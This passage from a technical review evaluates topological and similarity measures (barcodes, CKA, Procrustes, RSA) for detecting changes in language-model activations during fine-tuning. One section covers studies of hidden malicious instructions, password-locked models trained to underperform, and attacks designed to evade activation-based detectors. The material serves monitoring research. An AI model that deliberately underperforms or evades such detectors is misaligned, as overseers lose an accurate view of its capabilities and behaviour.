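No distance changes by more than 0.02, but their order reverses. RSA with Spearman's correlation and NTS-E both fall from 1 to −1, and NTS-M falls to −0.5. The same would happen if the differences were a million times smaller. The H0 bars have lengths of 1.00 and 1.01 both before and after the change.

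Real point clouds are less fragile than the three-prompt example. With 280,875 pairs, exchanging two neighboring ranks changes Spearman's correlation by less than 10⁻¹⁵. RSA changes noticeably only if a great many distances are nearly tied, which can happen in spaces with many dimensions because unrelated points tend to be about equally far apart. Using the distances themselves instead of their ranks removes the jumps, but the result can still be sensitive to small changes, since the ordinary correlation in the three-prompt example is also −1. A correlation is reliable only if the distances differ from one another by much more than the change being ignored.

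### Procrustes distance and CKA

The plain Procrustes distance has a guarantee as simple as the bottleneck theorem. It cannot exceed ‖Y − X‖, the Frobenius norm of the change (the square root of the sum of squared coordinate changes), because leaving X unchanged is one of the allowed rotations and the best rotation does at least as well. Centering the clouds first cannot increase this norm. When the gap closes, two prompts move 3 units each, which gives a norm of 4.24, and the Procrustes distance is 3.

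Procrustes distance is also a metric. It is symmetric, and it is zero only if the centered clouds are identical up to rotation and reflection. Unlike RTD, it obeys the triangle inequality, because rotating X onto Y and then Y onto Z leaves a total mismatch no larger than the sum of the two separate mismatches. This is useful for following a training run, since the distance from the first checkpoint to the last cannot exceed the sum of the distances between successive checkpoints.

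The Frobenius norm can be the same for one large change as for many small ones. It is 0.27 whether all 750 prompts move by 0.01 or only one prompt moves, by 0.27. The bottleneck distance is at most 0.02 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

CKA is stable relative to the size of the cloud. Let *s* be the largest singular value of the centered table X, which measures its spread along its widest direction, and let δ be ‖Y − X‖/*s*. The table of inner products then changes by at most (2δ + δ²)*s*², while its own norm is at least *s*². If θ is the angle whose cosine is CKA, it follows that

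sin θ ≤ 2δ + δ²

For δ = 0.01, CKA must be at least 0.9998. This is consistent with Davari and colleagues' finding that a single outlier can drive CKA toward 0, because the outlier has to move far relative to the spread of the cloud. The guarantee fails when all the prompts have nearly the same activation, because *s* is then close to 0 and a tiny absolute change can produce almost any value of CKA. Size-normalized Procrustes distance has the same weakness.

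The angle θ is a metric, but the more common 1 − CKA is not, because it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose that the four prompts form a square in cloud Y, that cloud X keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and that cloud Z keeps only the vertical one. CKA is 0.71 between X and Y, 0.71 between Y and Z, and 0 between X and Z. The 1 − CKA distances from X to Y and from Y to Z therefore add up to 0.59, which is less than the distance of 1 from X to Z. The corresponding angles are 45°, 45° and 90°, which satisfy the triangle inequality.

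### Stability does not promise detection

All these theorems bound a measure from above, which limits false alarms from small perturbations. They do not ensure that the measure will respond to an important change, because a measure that always returned zero would also satisfy every bound.

For example, a model could represent 750 prompts, half of them harmful, as points 10 units from the origin, each along its own perpendicular direction. Any two points would then be √200, or about 14.14, apart. A small refusal feature adds one more perpendicular coordinate, which is 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. This raises the distance between a harmful prompt and a harmless one to √204, or about 14.28.

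If fine-tuning deletes the feature, those distances fall by 0.14 and all the others stay the same. The bottleneck theorem guarantees that the barcode moves by no more than 0.14. Only one of the 749 finite H0 bars changes, from 14.28 to 14.14. A probe that relied on the deleted coordinate would drop from perfect accuracy to chance.

Shrinking every activation by 1% would also give a bottleneck distance of 0.14. The Wasserstein distance with *q* = 1 would be about 106 for the shrinkage and 0.14 for the loss of the refusal feature, so a detector based on it would rank the two changes in the wrong order.

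The difficulty comes from Pythagoras's theorem. A perpendicular gap of size *g* increases a distance *D* by only about *g*²/(2*D*) when *g* is small compared with *D*. Halving the gap therefore reduces its effect to about a quarter.

CKA does better in this example. It falls to 0.965 when the feature disappears, and the 1% shrinkage does not affect it. The deleted coordinate differs only slightly between any two prompts, but the difference is consistent across all 750, so the coordinate has more variance than any other direction. This result depends on the cloud being evenly spread, because CKA would barely fall if a few other directions had much larger variance.

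Guaranteeing detection would require a lower bound, such as a theorem that deleting a refusal feature of a given size always changes the measure by at least some amount. The membership swap rules out such a theorem for barcode distances on the whole cloud, because it shows that the distance can be exactly 0 after a large rearrangement. Procrustes distance is never 0 when the cloud has changed shape, but it can be too small to distinguish from the effects of ordinary drift.

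| Measure | Guarantee | How the guarantee measures change | What can break or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck distance | Cannot exceed the change in the data | Largest change in any pairwise distance | One outlying prompt makes the bound very loose |
| Wasserstein distance, *q* = 1 or 2 | Bounded, but for loops the constant grows with the number of prompts | Combined movement of all points | Many small changes |
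| Bar counts, mean and median H1 lengths | None | – | Very short bars that appear or vanish |
| RTD and SRTD barcodes | Same as the bottleneck distance | Largest change in either distance table | Dividing by a quantile changes which distances count |
| RTD, RTD-lite and SRTD-lite scores | Continuous, but the bound grows with the number of bars | Largest change in either distance table | Many small changes |
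| NTS | None | – | Near-ties, or a change in which prompts the trees link |
| RSA (Spearman) | None | – | Many nearly equal distances |
| Plain Procrustes distance | Metric; cannot exceed the change in the data | Frobenius norm | Outliers and many small changes both loosen the bound |
| Size-normalized Procrustes distance | Continuous | Frobenius norm relative to the size of the cloud | A cloud that is nearly a single point |
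| CKA | Continuous; its angle is a metric | Frobenius norm relative to the widest direction | A cloud that is nearly a single point, or a very distant outlier |

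## How much of a measured distance is sampling noise?

Running the same prompts through the same two checkpoints always gives the same distance, apart from rounding. A different list of prompts would give a different distance. Stability theorems don't bound this difference, because they bound the effect of moving the given points, not of choosing different ones. Sampling noise is most serious for point clouds with few points and many dimensions, such as 750 prompts with 4,096 coordinates each.

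### Why distances become nearly equal

Sampling noise in activations comes from differences between prompts in wording, length, topic and much else, not from measurement error. This variation spreads over many directions. Suppose it adds an independent random amount with variance ν to each of *d* coordinates. The squared distance between two prompts is then a sum of *d* random terms, and its average is 2ν*d*. Deviations above and below the average largely cancel, so almost every distance is close to √(2ν*d*). With ν = 1 and *d* = 4,096, this value is 90.5, and if the variation is normally distributed, a typical distance is within about 1 of it.

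If harmful and harmless prompts also differ by 4 units along one direction, the typical distance between a harmful prompt and a harmless one rises from 90.51 to 90.60. Random variation hides this increase completely, although a probe along that direction would classify about 98% of the prompts correctly.

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, analyze how high-dimensional noise affects barcodes. They take a fixed number of points that occupy only a few dimensions, add random noise to every coordinate, and let the number of coordinates grow. The noisy cloud approaches a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle, in which all points are equally far apart. In the barcode of a regular simplex, all H0 bars have the same length and no bars represent loops.

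The H0 bottleneck distance between the original and noisy clouds grows like √(2ν*d*)/2, which is about 45 in the example. As *d* increases, the noisy cloud's loops appear at larger scales, but the range of scales over which each loop persists stays bounded and so becomes negligible relative to the scale at which it appears. This is consistent with the stability theorem, because the noise moves each point by about √(ν*d*), or 64 units in the example.

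Real activations are less extreme because a few directions often account for most of their variance. For normally distributed clouds, the relative spread of the distances is about 1/√(2*D*), where *D* is the effective number of dimensions. That spread is 1.1% for *D* = 4,096 but 14% for *D* = 25. The number of coordinates alone therefore doesn't show how badly a cloud is affected.

### A circle lost in noise

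Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, measured the problem on shapes with known holes. In the simplest test, they placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in up to 50 dimensions and added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Their score is the difference in length between the longest and second-longest loop bars, divided by the length of the longest. It is near 1 when one loop bar is much longer than the rest. They set it to 0 when every loop disappeared before the threshold had risen 25% above the value at which that loop appeared.

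In 50 dimensions, the score based on ordinary distances fell to 0 at σ of about 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, it was 0 in about 30 or more dimensions. At that noise level in 50 dimensions, two points from the same place on the circle are about 2.5 units apart, more than the circle's diameter. Points from opposite sides are about 3.2 units apart, so the circle adds little to the distances.

Damrich and colleagues recommend replacing ordinary distances with spectral distances, which they compute on a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbors. One of these, effective resistance, is based on how many steps a random walker needs to get from one point to another and back. Another, diffusion distance, compares where walkers from the two points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. Both are small when many routes connect two points, so a few stray links have little effect on them.

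Spectral distances still detected the circle at σ = 0.25 in 50 dimensions. In a test with half as much noise and up to 5,000 dimensions, they eventually failed too, but only at more than ten times as many dimensions as ordinary distances. They also did best on six single-cell gene-activity datasets where biologists know which loops to expect. But there is no proof that they overcome the problem, and they needed densely sampled shapes, which a few hundred prompts may not provide.

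The spectral distances also discard information that matters for detecting changed goals, because the graph records only which points are neighbors. If fine-tuning halves the gap between two well-separated groups of prompts, every prompt can keep the same neighbors, in which case the spectral distances don't change.

Hiraoka and colleagues propose a different remedy, normalized principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions with the most variance and rescales them to equal variance. They prove that the barcode then stays within a bounded distance of the original as the dimension grows. This bound doesn't mean that the method recovers the original structure, because a step in their proof shows that the barcode of the reduced data approaches the one that pure noise would give after the same treatment. The analyst must also know how many directions to keep. In Damrich and colleagues'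 tests, keeping too many or too few made the results worse.

### Barcodes of a structureless cloud

A simple control is to compute the same summaries for random points. Malhotra and colleagues did this with a normally distributed cloud with as many points and dimensions as their activation clouds but no structure. It produced about 238 loops and an H0 persistence entropy of about 5.07.

The loops come from small irregularities. In a perfect simplex, all links would appear at once and fill every triangle immediately. In a random cloud, some links appear slightly early and form loops that last until the missing links appear. Finding 200 loops in a cloud of activations is therefore evidence of structure only if they last longer or are more numerous than those in a matched random cloud.

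The entropy was already at its maximum. Malhotra and colleagues computed each barcode from 160 points, which gives 159 finite H0 bars. Entropy is greatest, at ln 159 = 5.07, when all bars have equal length. Near this maximum, the entropy changes little when bar lengths change. If bar lengths vary by a fraction *c* of their average, the entropy falls by only about *c*²/2.

| 159 H0 bars | Entropy |
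|---|---|
| All equal | 5.07 |
| Lengths vary by 14% | 5.06 |
| Lengths vary by 30% | 5.02 |
| One bar ten times as long as the others | 4.99 |

The last row could represent two groups of prompts with a very large gap between them, and even that gap lowers the entropy by less than 2%. The fine-tuned models' clouds had entropies close to that of the random cloud. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the useful information is in how their 41 statistics change together, rather than in single numbers such as this one.

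### What subsampling can establish

Finding the barcode of a large point cloud takes a lot of computation, so researchers often compute barcodes for many smaller subsamples and average the results. Fay and colleagues justify this with convergence theorems by Chazal and others. Under mild assumptions about how the points are drawn, a sample's barcode approaches the population's barcode at a known rate as the sample grows.

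These theorems concern a growing number of points in a fixed space, whereas Hiraoka and colleagues keep the number of points fixed and let the dimension grow. A few hundred prompts in thousands of dimensions are closer to the second case. Convergence can also be very slow, because halving the spacing between neighboring points takes about four times as many points on a surface but about 1,000 times as many in a ten-dimensional shape.

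The average over many subsamples of 160 prompts estimates the typical barcode of 160 prompts, not that of the population, so drawing more subsamples doesn't make up for their small size. Points in smaller samples are more widely spaced, which usually makes the H0 bars longer, so a difference between two checkpoints is hard to interpret unless both samples are the same size.

Subsamples of one cloud also overlap. Malhotra and colleagues analyzed each kind of prompt separately, which gave clouds of 250 points, and drew 64 subsamples of 160 from each. Two such subsamples share about 102 prompts on average. For a simple statistic such as a mean, all 64 together are only as informative about new prompts as 1.5 independent samples of 160. Treating them as 64 independent observations would make the standard error about 11 times too small.

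Malhotra and colleagues demonstrate this error on their own data. When they treated the subsamples as independent, the *p*-values for differences between training objectives fell far below 0.05. For their main analysis, they averaged the 64 subsamples into one observation for each combination of model, objective, prompt type, layer and checkpoint. They also trained three models with three random seeds per objective, giving nine separate runs per model. These runs can be divided among the three objectives in 1,680 ways, so the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.0006. With only one run per objective, swapping the labels leaves their test statistic unchanged, so no test is possible.

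Overlap between subsamples can also affect classifiers. Fay and colleagues drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 ordinary prompts and 64 of 4,096 prompts with hidden malicious instructions, from a collection of over 62,000. A classifier trained on 70% of the subsamples labeled all the others correctly. But each set of 64 subsamples contains 262,144 draws, so many prompts in the test subsamples must also have been in the training ones. The perfect score doesn't show how well the classifier would do on entirely new prompts.

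### Why CKA is too high in small samples

With few prompts and many coordinates, CKA is high even for unrelated clouds. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random tables. For two tables with *N* prompts and *P* coordinates each, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ *P* / (*P* + *N* + 1)

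With 4,096 coordinates, this chance level is 0.94 for 250 prompts, 0.85 for 750 and 0.29 for 10,000. Getting it below 0.05 would take about 78,000 prompts.

The chance level of real activations depends on how evenly their variance is spread. If an analyst shuffles the prompts in one table, the average of linear CKA over all shuffles is

√(*D*ₓ*D*ᵧ) / (*N* − 1)

where *D*ₓ and *D*ᵧ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two sampled clouds. With 750 prompts and about 25 effective dimensions, this is only 0.03. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also ties the chance level to effective dimension rather than to the number of coordinates, and its predictions typically matched the results of actual shuffles to within 0.1%.

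A fine-tuned model is always related to its parent, but CKA's upward bias still matters because it hides change. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the bias persists when two point clouds share real structure. In a simple random model with 750 prompts and 4,096 equally variable coordinates, a true CKA of 0.5 would appear as 0.92.

The bias comes from each prompt's inner product with itself. These products are large and positive in both tables, so they make the tables look alike. The corrected version, debiased CKA, sets them to zero. If K̃ and L̃ are the tables of inner products with zeros on the diagonal, it computes

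H(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) − 2 × sum(K̃L̃)/(*N* − 2) + sum(K̃) × sum(L̃)/((*N* − 1)(*N* − 2))] / (*N*(*N* − 3))

where sum adds up all the entries of a table. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)). It can be negative, and its average over all shuffles is 0. Chun and colleagues note that a small bias remains, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

| Four-prompt example | CKA | Debiased CKA |
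|---|---|---|
| Gap closed | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Membership swapped | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| Average over all shuffles | 0.37 | 0 |

The 0.12 for the swap is below the chance level, so it isn't evidence of even weak similarity. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to language-model representations raised ordinary CKA, as did shuffling, but neither raised debiased CKA.

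Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the prompts many times, find the score that shuffled data rarely exceed, and count anything below it as 0. They then rescale the higher scores so that the maximum is still 1. When they take the best score across many layers, they do the same for each shuffle, because the best of many scores is high by chance. An alarm that uses the largest distance at any layer needs the same correction. With 32 independent layers and a 5% false alarm rate at each, at least one would raise a false alarm 81% of the time. Neighboring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower.

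Shuffling only checks whether two point clouds are related at all, and we already know that a model and its fine-tuned copy are. Detecting an unusual change requires comparing it with the changes that harmless fine-tunes produce.

### Sampling error in Procrustes distance and RSA

Procrustes distance is too small in small samples. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, explain that the best rotation fits accidental features of the sample as well as real ones. The extreme case is again the regular simplex, which can be rotated exactly onto any other of the same size, however the prompts are assigned to its corners. Two unrelated clouds of this shape and size therefore have a Procrustes distance of 0 and a CKA of 1. Random clouds with 750 prompts and 4,096 coordinates come close, with a Procrustes cosine of roughly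 0.95.

Pospisil and colleagues prove that the error can shrink as slowly as one over the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it can take four times as many prompts. If the number of coordinates doubles, keeping the same error takes twice as many prompts in their worst-case example and four times as many under their more conservative general guarantee.

They also offer an estimator with less bias but more random error. They tested it on recordings of mouse visual cortex, using groups of 40 neurons and 400 images. When the true similarity was 0, the new estimator was correct on average, while the ordinary one was too high. When the true similarity was 1, the new estimator did worse, and its confidence intervals spanned almost the whole range from 0 to 1. With about 2,800 images, the interval for the true similarity of two groups narrowed to between 0.25 and 0.75. These recordings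 were very noisy, so model activations should be easier to compare. The ordinary estimator's bias is largest for clouds that are far apart, so it affects large changes more than the slight ones that fine-tuning often produces.

RSA avoids this bias because it uses no self-comparisons and subtracts the average from each list, which makes its average over all shuffles exactly 0. It still has sampling error, and its 280,875 distances are not independent, since they all come from the same 750 prompts.

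### Sample size and the RTD family

Because RTD and its variants add up bar lengths, their scores tend to grow with the number of prompts. Dividing by the number of links only partly corrects for this, because the links usually get shorter as prompts are added.

Wang and Hu designed NTS to avoid this problem, but its chance level is below 0. It compares the pairs of points linked in either cloud's spanning tree. In unrelated clouds, pairs from the first tree are close together in the first cloud and usually far apart in the second, and the reverse holds for pairs from the second tree. If the two groups separate completely when ranked by distance in each cloud, the expected NTS-E is about −0.75, so a score of 0 would indicate considerable similarity.

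### Computing cost and sample sizes in practice

Computing time limits how far a larger sample can reduce these problems. Damrich and colleagues state that the worst-case time for detecting loops grows with the sixth power of the number of points, although practical software is usually much faster. Computing a spanning tree takes time proportional to the square of the number of points.

| Measure | Effect of doubling the number of prompts on computing time | Sample sizes in published comparisons |
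|---|---|---|
| H1 bars | Up to 64 times | 160 (Malhotra and colleagues) to 4,096 (Fay and colleagues) |
| RTD | Up to 64 times | Usually 500 |
| RTD-lite, SRTD-lite, NTS-E | About 4 times | 1,000 prompts; up to 50,000 images |
| RSA | Slightly more than 4 times | 62 images to 5,000 images |
| CKA | 2 times with the table of coordinates, 4 times with the table of prompts | 1,000 prompts; up to 50,000 images |
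| Procrustes | Up to 8 times with fewer prompts than coordinates, about 2 times with many more | 400 to 2,800 images |

In Wang and Hu's test with 5,000 to 30,000 images, NTS-E was the fastest of the three spanning-tree measures and RTD-lite the slowest. NTS-E also needs only two tables of distances in memory at once, while the others need three. At 30,000 points and four bytes per distance, two tables take 7.2 gigabytes and three take 10.8. CKA's coordinate formula needs no tables of this kind.

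## What has persistent homology shown about models during fine-tuning?

The most direct evidence comes from Malhotra and colleagues, who tracked the barcodes of four language models through fine-tuning. The barcodes changed fastest within the first 20 training steps. These early changes were much the same whether the training data concerned helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Differences between the finished models are less certain because there was only one run per objective.

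### Four models and three training objectives

The models were TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. Phi-3 could already follow instructions, while the other three were base models, which had only learned to predict text. The training data was the answers people preferred in a public dataset of conversations. One copy of each model trained on the dataset's helpful part, one on its harmless part and one on a mixture. All runs used LoRA with *r* = 8 and 32 examples per step. The two smaller models made about three passes through 3,000 examples, and the two larger ones made about two passes through 6,000.

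Malhotra and colleagues base their main results on the 250 prompts with harmful requests and on the fourth of the five layers they recorded. Their central measure is the Wasserstein distance, with *q* = 2, between the H1 barcodes of successive checkpoints, which they call topological velocity because it measures how fast the loops change. Later changes can undo earlier ones, so a model with high velocity may still end up close to where it started. An auditor of a finished model would care more about its distance from the original checkpoint.

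### An early burst of change

In runs checkpointed every 5 steps, velocity peaked early and then declined. The table gives the step when velocity peaked, followed by the step when the model's output changed fastest.

| Model | Helpful data | Harmless data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 15 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10 / 15 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 10 |

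To test whether the change was concentrated at the start, Malhotra and colleagues computed the share of total velocity that fell in the first third of the period. They shuffled the order of the checkpoints 2,000 times and recomputed the share each time. The true order gave a significantly larger share in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data. The exception was Gemma trained on helpful data (*p* = 0.12). They repeated these runs with three random seeds for every model except Phi-3, and velocity followed nearly the same curve each time.

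The early burst is therefore a reliable finding for these models, but it may be unrelated to values or refusal. The shuffling test rules out change that is spread evenly over training, but any model that learns quickly at first and slowly later would pass it. All the runs used the same dataset of conversations, and none used an unrelated task such as arithmetic for comparison. The first steps may mostly teach a base model the format of a conversation.

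A burst of topological change may also partly reflect large training updates, whatever the model is learning. Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, used topological summaries to compare 30 checkpoints of the language model OLMo 2 1B. In the second stage of its training, the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, falls steadily to zero. The checkpoints differed considerably while the rate was high and converged as it fell.

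Malhotra and colleagues also report that the burst comes earlier in larger models. This pattern comes from only four models, which differ in much more than size. In four of the six runs with Phi-3 and Mistral, velocity was highest at the first checkpoint after the start, so the true peak could be anywhere in the first five steps.

### Changes in refusal and output

The base models refused 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout training, even when trained on the harmless data. Phi-3's refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data. These rates come from 60 prompts, so 2–3% is one or two refusals and 8% is about five.

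Malhotra and colleagues conclude that a base model can reorganize internally without a visible change in coarse measures of behavior. Another possible explanation is that the barcodes changed for reasons unrelated to refusal, in which case an alarm based on velocity would have been a false alarm for refusal in all three base models. A later change in behavior that the early barcodes predicted would be evidence for the first explanation.

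Phi-3 is the most informative model for detecting a goal-relevant change, because its refusals did change. But it is the only model without repeated runs, so its results don't show how much the barcodes or the refusal rate would vary between runs on the same data.

Malhotra and colleagues also used a more sensitive measure of behavior, the change in next-token probabilities between successive checkpoints. Topological velocity peaked 5 steps before this measure did in five of nine runs, and at the same step in the other four. If leads and lags were equally likely, five leads and no lags would occur about 3% of the time. But runs of the same model are not independent, and the comparison does not include TinyLlama. A lead of 5 steps, or one checkpoint, would also be of little use as a warning, since both peaks fall within the first 20 steps.

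### Do training objectives leave distinct signatures?

Malhotra and colleagues report that helpful, harmless and mixed training leave distinguishable topological signatures. For the most distinct pair of objectives, a few statistics on loops differed by about one to two standard deviations. They also compared the full 41-number summaries using energy distance, which is large when points from different groups are farther apart than points from the same group. The energy distance ranged from 0.31 to 0.55 for TinyLlama and from 1.02 to 1.35 for Gemma, with wide confidence intervals, but it would normally be positive even between two runs with the same objective.

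The objectives moved the summaries in similar directions, with a median cosine of 0.79 to 0.94 between directions, depending on the model. Some of this similarity is automatic because all the runs of a model start from the same checkpoint. Two displacements from a shared start to unrelated random points would have a cosine of about 0.5. The observed values are well above that, so the objectives differed mainly in how far they moved the summaries, with harmless training generally moving them farthest. Distance alone is weak evidence of which objective was used, since more training or a higher learning rate might have the same effect.

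H0 persistence entropy fell during training in the three base models but rose in Phi-3. Malhotra and colleagues attribute the difference to Phi-3's earlier instruction training, but with only one such model, other differences between the models could also explain it. If they are right, neither a rise nor a fall in entropy could serve as a warning sign for all models.

The three-seed runs allow a permutation test, but only for the first steps of training. The test takes the squared differences between the objectives' average summaries at each checkpoint and adds them up. It then measures how often randomly regrouping the nine runs gives a total at least as large.

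| Model | Separation | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.74 | 0.998 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 23.6 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.93 |

During the early burst, the objectives were less distinguishable than chance would predict. If the nine runs of each model were interchangeable, three *p*-values of at least 0.92 would occur only about one time in 2,000.

A likely explanation is that the random seed affects the barcodes more than the objective does. Each objective has one run with each seed, so averaging the runs largely cancels the seeds' effects. Random regroupings upset this balance and create larger differences. If so, the test could miss a small real effect of the objective. Shuffling the objectives only among runs with the same seed would be fairer, but it allows only 36 distinct groupings, so *p* could not fall below about 0.03.

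Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the objectives separate mainly by the end of training. That conclusion rests largely on a single run per objective, and their test is undefined for single runs. They also trained a probe on the 41 numbers that could distinguish the runs by step 50 to 100, even where refusal had not changed. But two runs that differ only in random seed might be just as easy to distinguish. Showing that the objectives themselves separate would take several full-length runs per objective, with larger differences between objectives than between seeds.

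The choice of tokens also affected the result. When Malhotra and colleagues used the last 16 tokens of each prompt instead of only the last one, the number of significant differences between objectives fell from 12 of 30 comparisons to none in Phi-3, and from 10 to 1 in Mistral. The test was exploratory and treated overlapping subsamples as independent, so the drop is more informative than the counts themselves.

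### Comparison with simpler measures

Barcodes are worth the extra computation only if they detect something that simpler measures miss. Malhotra and colleagues compared them with three simpler measures on the same activations: how far the average activation moved, the total variance, and the mean distance between prompts. All three also showed the early burst. In Gemma, the movement of the average activation and the total variance had both fallen to their lowest levels by about step 35, while topological velocity remained elevated. Phi-3 showed a similar pattern.

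They take this as evidence that the barcodes track a continuing reorganization that the simpler measures miss. Noise could also contribute, because a Wasserstein distance adds up small changes in many short loops. One could check this by computing the distance between two barcodes of the same checkpoint, taken from different prompts. If this distance were close to the late velocity, most of the apparent reorganization would be noise.

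The study did not compare barcodes with CKA, Procrustes distance or RSA. Those measures might also have remained elevated, because they track individual prompts, whereas the three simpler measures each reduce the whole cloud to one quantity. The results therefore suggest that barcodes contain information beyond a cloud's average position and spread, but not that they outperform CKA, Procrustes distance or RSA.

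### Detecting deliberate damage to word meanings

Ashoff and Rodu also tested topological measures on a change they designed. To erase the differences in meaning between a set of words, they used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-1B on sentences claiming that every word in the set meant "to go to an aquarium". They then made the adaptation progressively stronger and compared the words' activations in 284 example sentences.

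As the adaptation grew stronger, the activations moved away from those of the original model and toward an artificial point cloud in which all words are equally far apart. The distance increased with the size of the intended change, as it should in a detector. The Wasserstein distance between persistence landscapes was significant only for the stronger adaptations, while a statistic based on energy distance also detected the weaker ones.

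However, their test treats overlapping subsamples of the same sentences as independent observations, which can make *p*-values far too small. The experiment also lacked harmless adaptations of similar strength for comparison, so it does not show that the measures respond specifically to lost meaning. The results concern word meanings and may not extend to values or refusal.

### Hidden instructions and deliberate underperformance

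Fay and colleagues used barcodes to study how a model responds to different inputs. In their main experiment, they gave ordinary prompts and prompts with hidden malicious instructions to six instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In a second experiment, they used versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that they had fine-tuned to answer certain questions incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password.

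Both experiments compare two kinds of input to one model, rather than the model before and after fine-tuning. In the password experiment, the weights are the same whether the model performs well or badly, and only the prompt differs.

Hidden instructions usually produced fewer loops, which appeared at larger scales and persisted over a wider range of scales. Clusters also joined at larger scales, so the activations were more spread out. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression", meaning that the cloud of activations has a simpler structure, not that it is smaller. The pattern held in most layers of most models, but in Llama 3 70B the number of loops rose in some layers and fell in others, and in Phi-3-mini hidden instructions increased the number of loops in the last layer.

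The models trained to underperform followed the pattern less consistently. In Llama 3 8B, underperformance produced fewer loops, at larger scales, in all five layers. The table shows the changes in Mistral 7B relative to ordinary prompts or to prompts with the password.

| Layer | Hidden instructions: average loop birth | Hidden instructions: number of loops | Underperforming: average loop birth | Underperforming: number of loops |
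|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | −4 | +0.005 | −27 |
| 8 | +0.03 | −119 | +0.19 | −14 |
| 16 | +0.24 | −155 | −0.04 | −11 |
| 24 | +0.57 | −154 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 32 | +14.7 | −166 | −14.6 | −9 |

In the last layer, loops appeared at much larger scales under attack and at much smaller scales during underperformance. These opposite shifts are hard to reconcile with a single signature of adversarial influence. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because a prompt with hidden instructions contains a second task, which could change the activations even if it were harmless.

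The barcode classifier was perfectly accurate in all six models, but each of its inputs was a cloud of 4,096 activations. The linear classifiers that Fay and colleagues used for comparison had to classify one activation at a time. Even so, the best linear classifier was 99.5% accurate at layer 1 of Mistral 7B and 100% accurate at the other four layers.

Classifying a whole cloud of activations is much easier than classifying a single activation. Suppose a property of the activations differs between the two kinds of prompt by a tenth of a standard deviation. The best cutoff would classify a single activation correctly 52% of the time. Averaging over 4,096 independent activations makes the difference 64 times as large relative to the noise, which raises the accuracy to 99.9%. A comparison of two checkpoints can also use whole clouds, so this is a legitimate advantage for detecting fine-tuning,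 but a fair linear baseline would have to average over the same number of activations.

Fay and colleagues also tested attacks from a public competition, some of which aimed to evade an activation-based detector. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, ordinary prompts produced 12 loops and attacks produced 4. However, the barcode for ordinary prompts had 64 H0 bars and the one for attacks had 50, which suggests that the clouds contained different numbers of points. Smaller clouds tend to have fewer loops, so this could explain some of the difference.

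Fay and colleagues also treated each neuron as a point, with its activation in one layer as the horizontal coordinate and its activation in the next layer as the vertical one. A single prompt gives a cloud of thousands of points in two dimensions, which avoids the problems of high-dimensional clouds. In Mistral, ordinary prompts had a greater total loop length than prompts with hidden instructions in early layers, but a smaller one in later layers. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the neurons, so it depends on how individual neurons change between layers.

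A similar plot could show fine-tuning, with each neuron's activation before and after training as its coordinates. This would make sense only if each neuron corresponds to the same neuron in both checkpoints. The plot could reveal a rotation of the prompt cloud, which would leave the cloud's barcode unchanged.

### Following loops from layer to layer

Comparing two barcodes does not show whether a loop in one cloud is the same loop as one in the other. Zigzag persistence addresses this by following features through a sequence of clouds. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) used it to follow prompts through the layers of a model.

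The method links each prompt to its four nearest neighbors in every layer, then fills in triangles and larger groups as in the Vietoris–Rips construction. Between each pair of adjacent layers, it inserts an intermediate stage that keeps only the links and groups present in both. Clusters and loops can then form or disappear from one layer to the next. Each bar shows the range of layers, rather than distances, over which a cluster or loop survives.

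This is a paired method because its intermediate stage matches links by prompt. In the four-prompt example, linking each prompt to its single nearest neighbor gives A–B and C–D before fine-tuning, and A–C and B–D after B and C swap positions. The two sets share no links, and only one H0 bar spans the change, whereas two would if nothing had changed. The method therefore detects the membership swap but not the halved gap, which leaves every prompt's nearest neighbor the same.

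Gardinazzi and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using groups of 500 prompts. Loops formed and vanished quickly in the early layers, while those that formed in the middle layers lasted longest. The layers after that made small adjustments, until the last two or three rearranged the prompts again. The effects of removing blocks of five layers broadly matched these phases. Without the early layers, the models did little better than chance on a reasoning test, while removing layers after the middle did much less harm.

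Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) later found a similar progression in three newer models in *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations*: rapid early change, a stable middle and a final rearrangement.

The same method could track one layer across successive checkpoints, rather than track one checkpoint across its layers. It would then show which relationships between prompts persist through fine-tuning. The 2024 study uses finished models and leaves analysis of training to future work.

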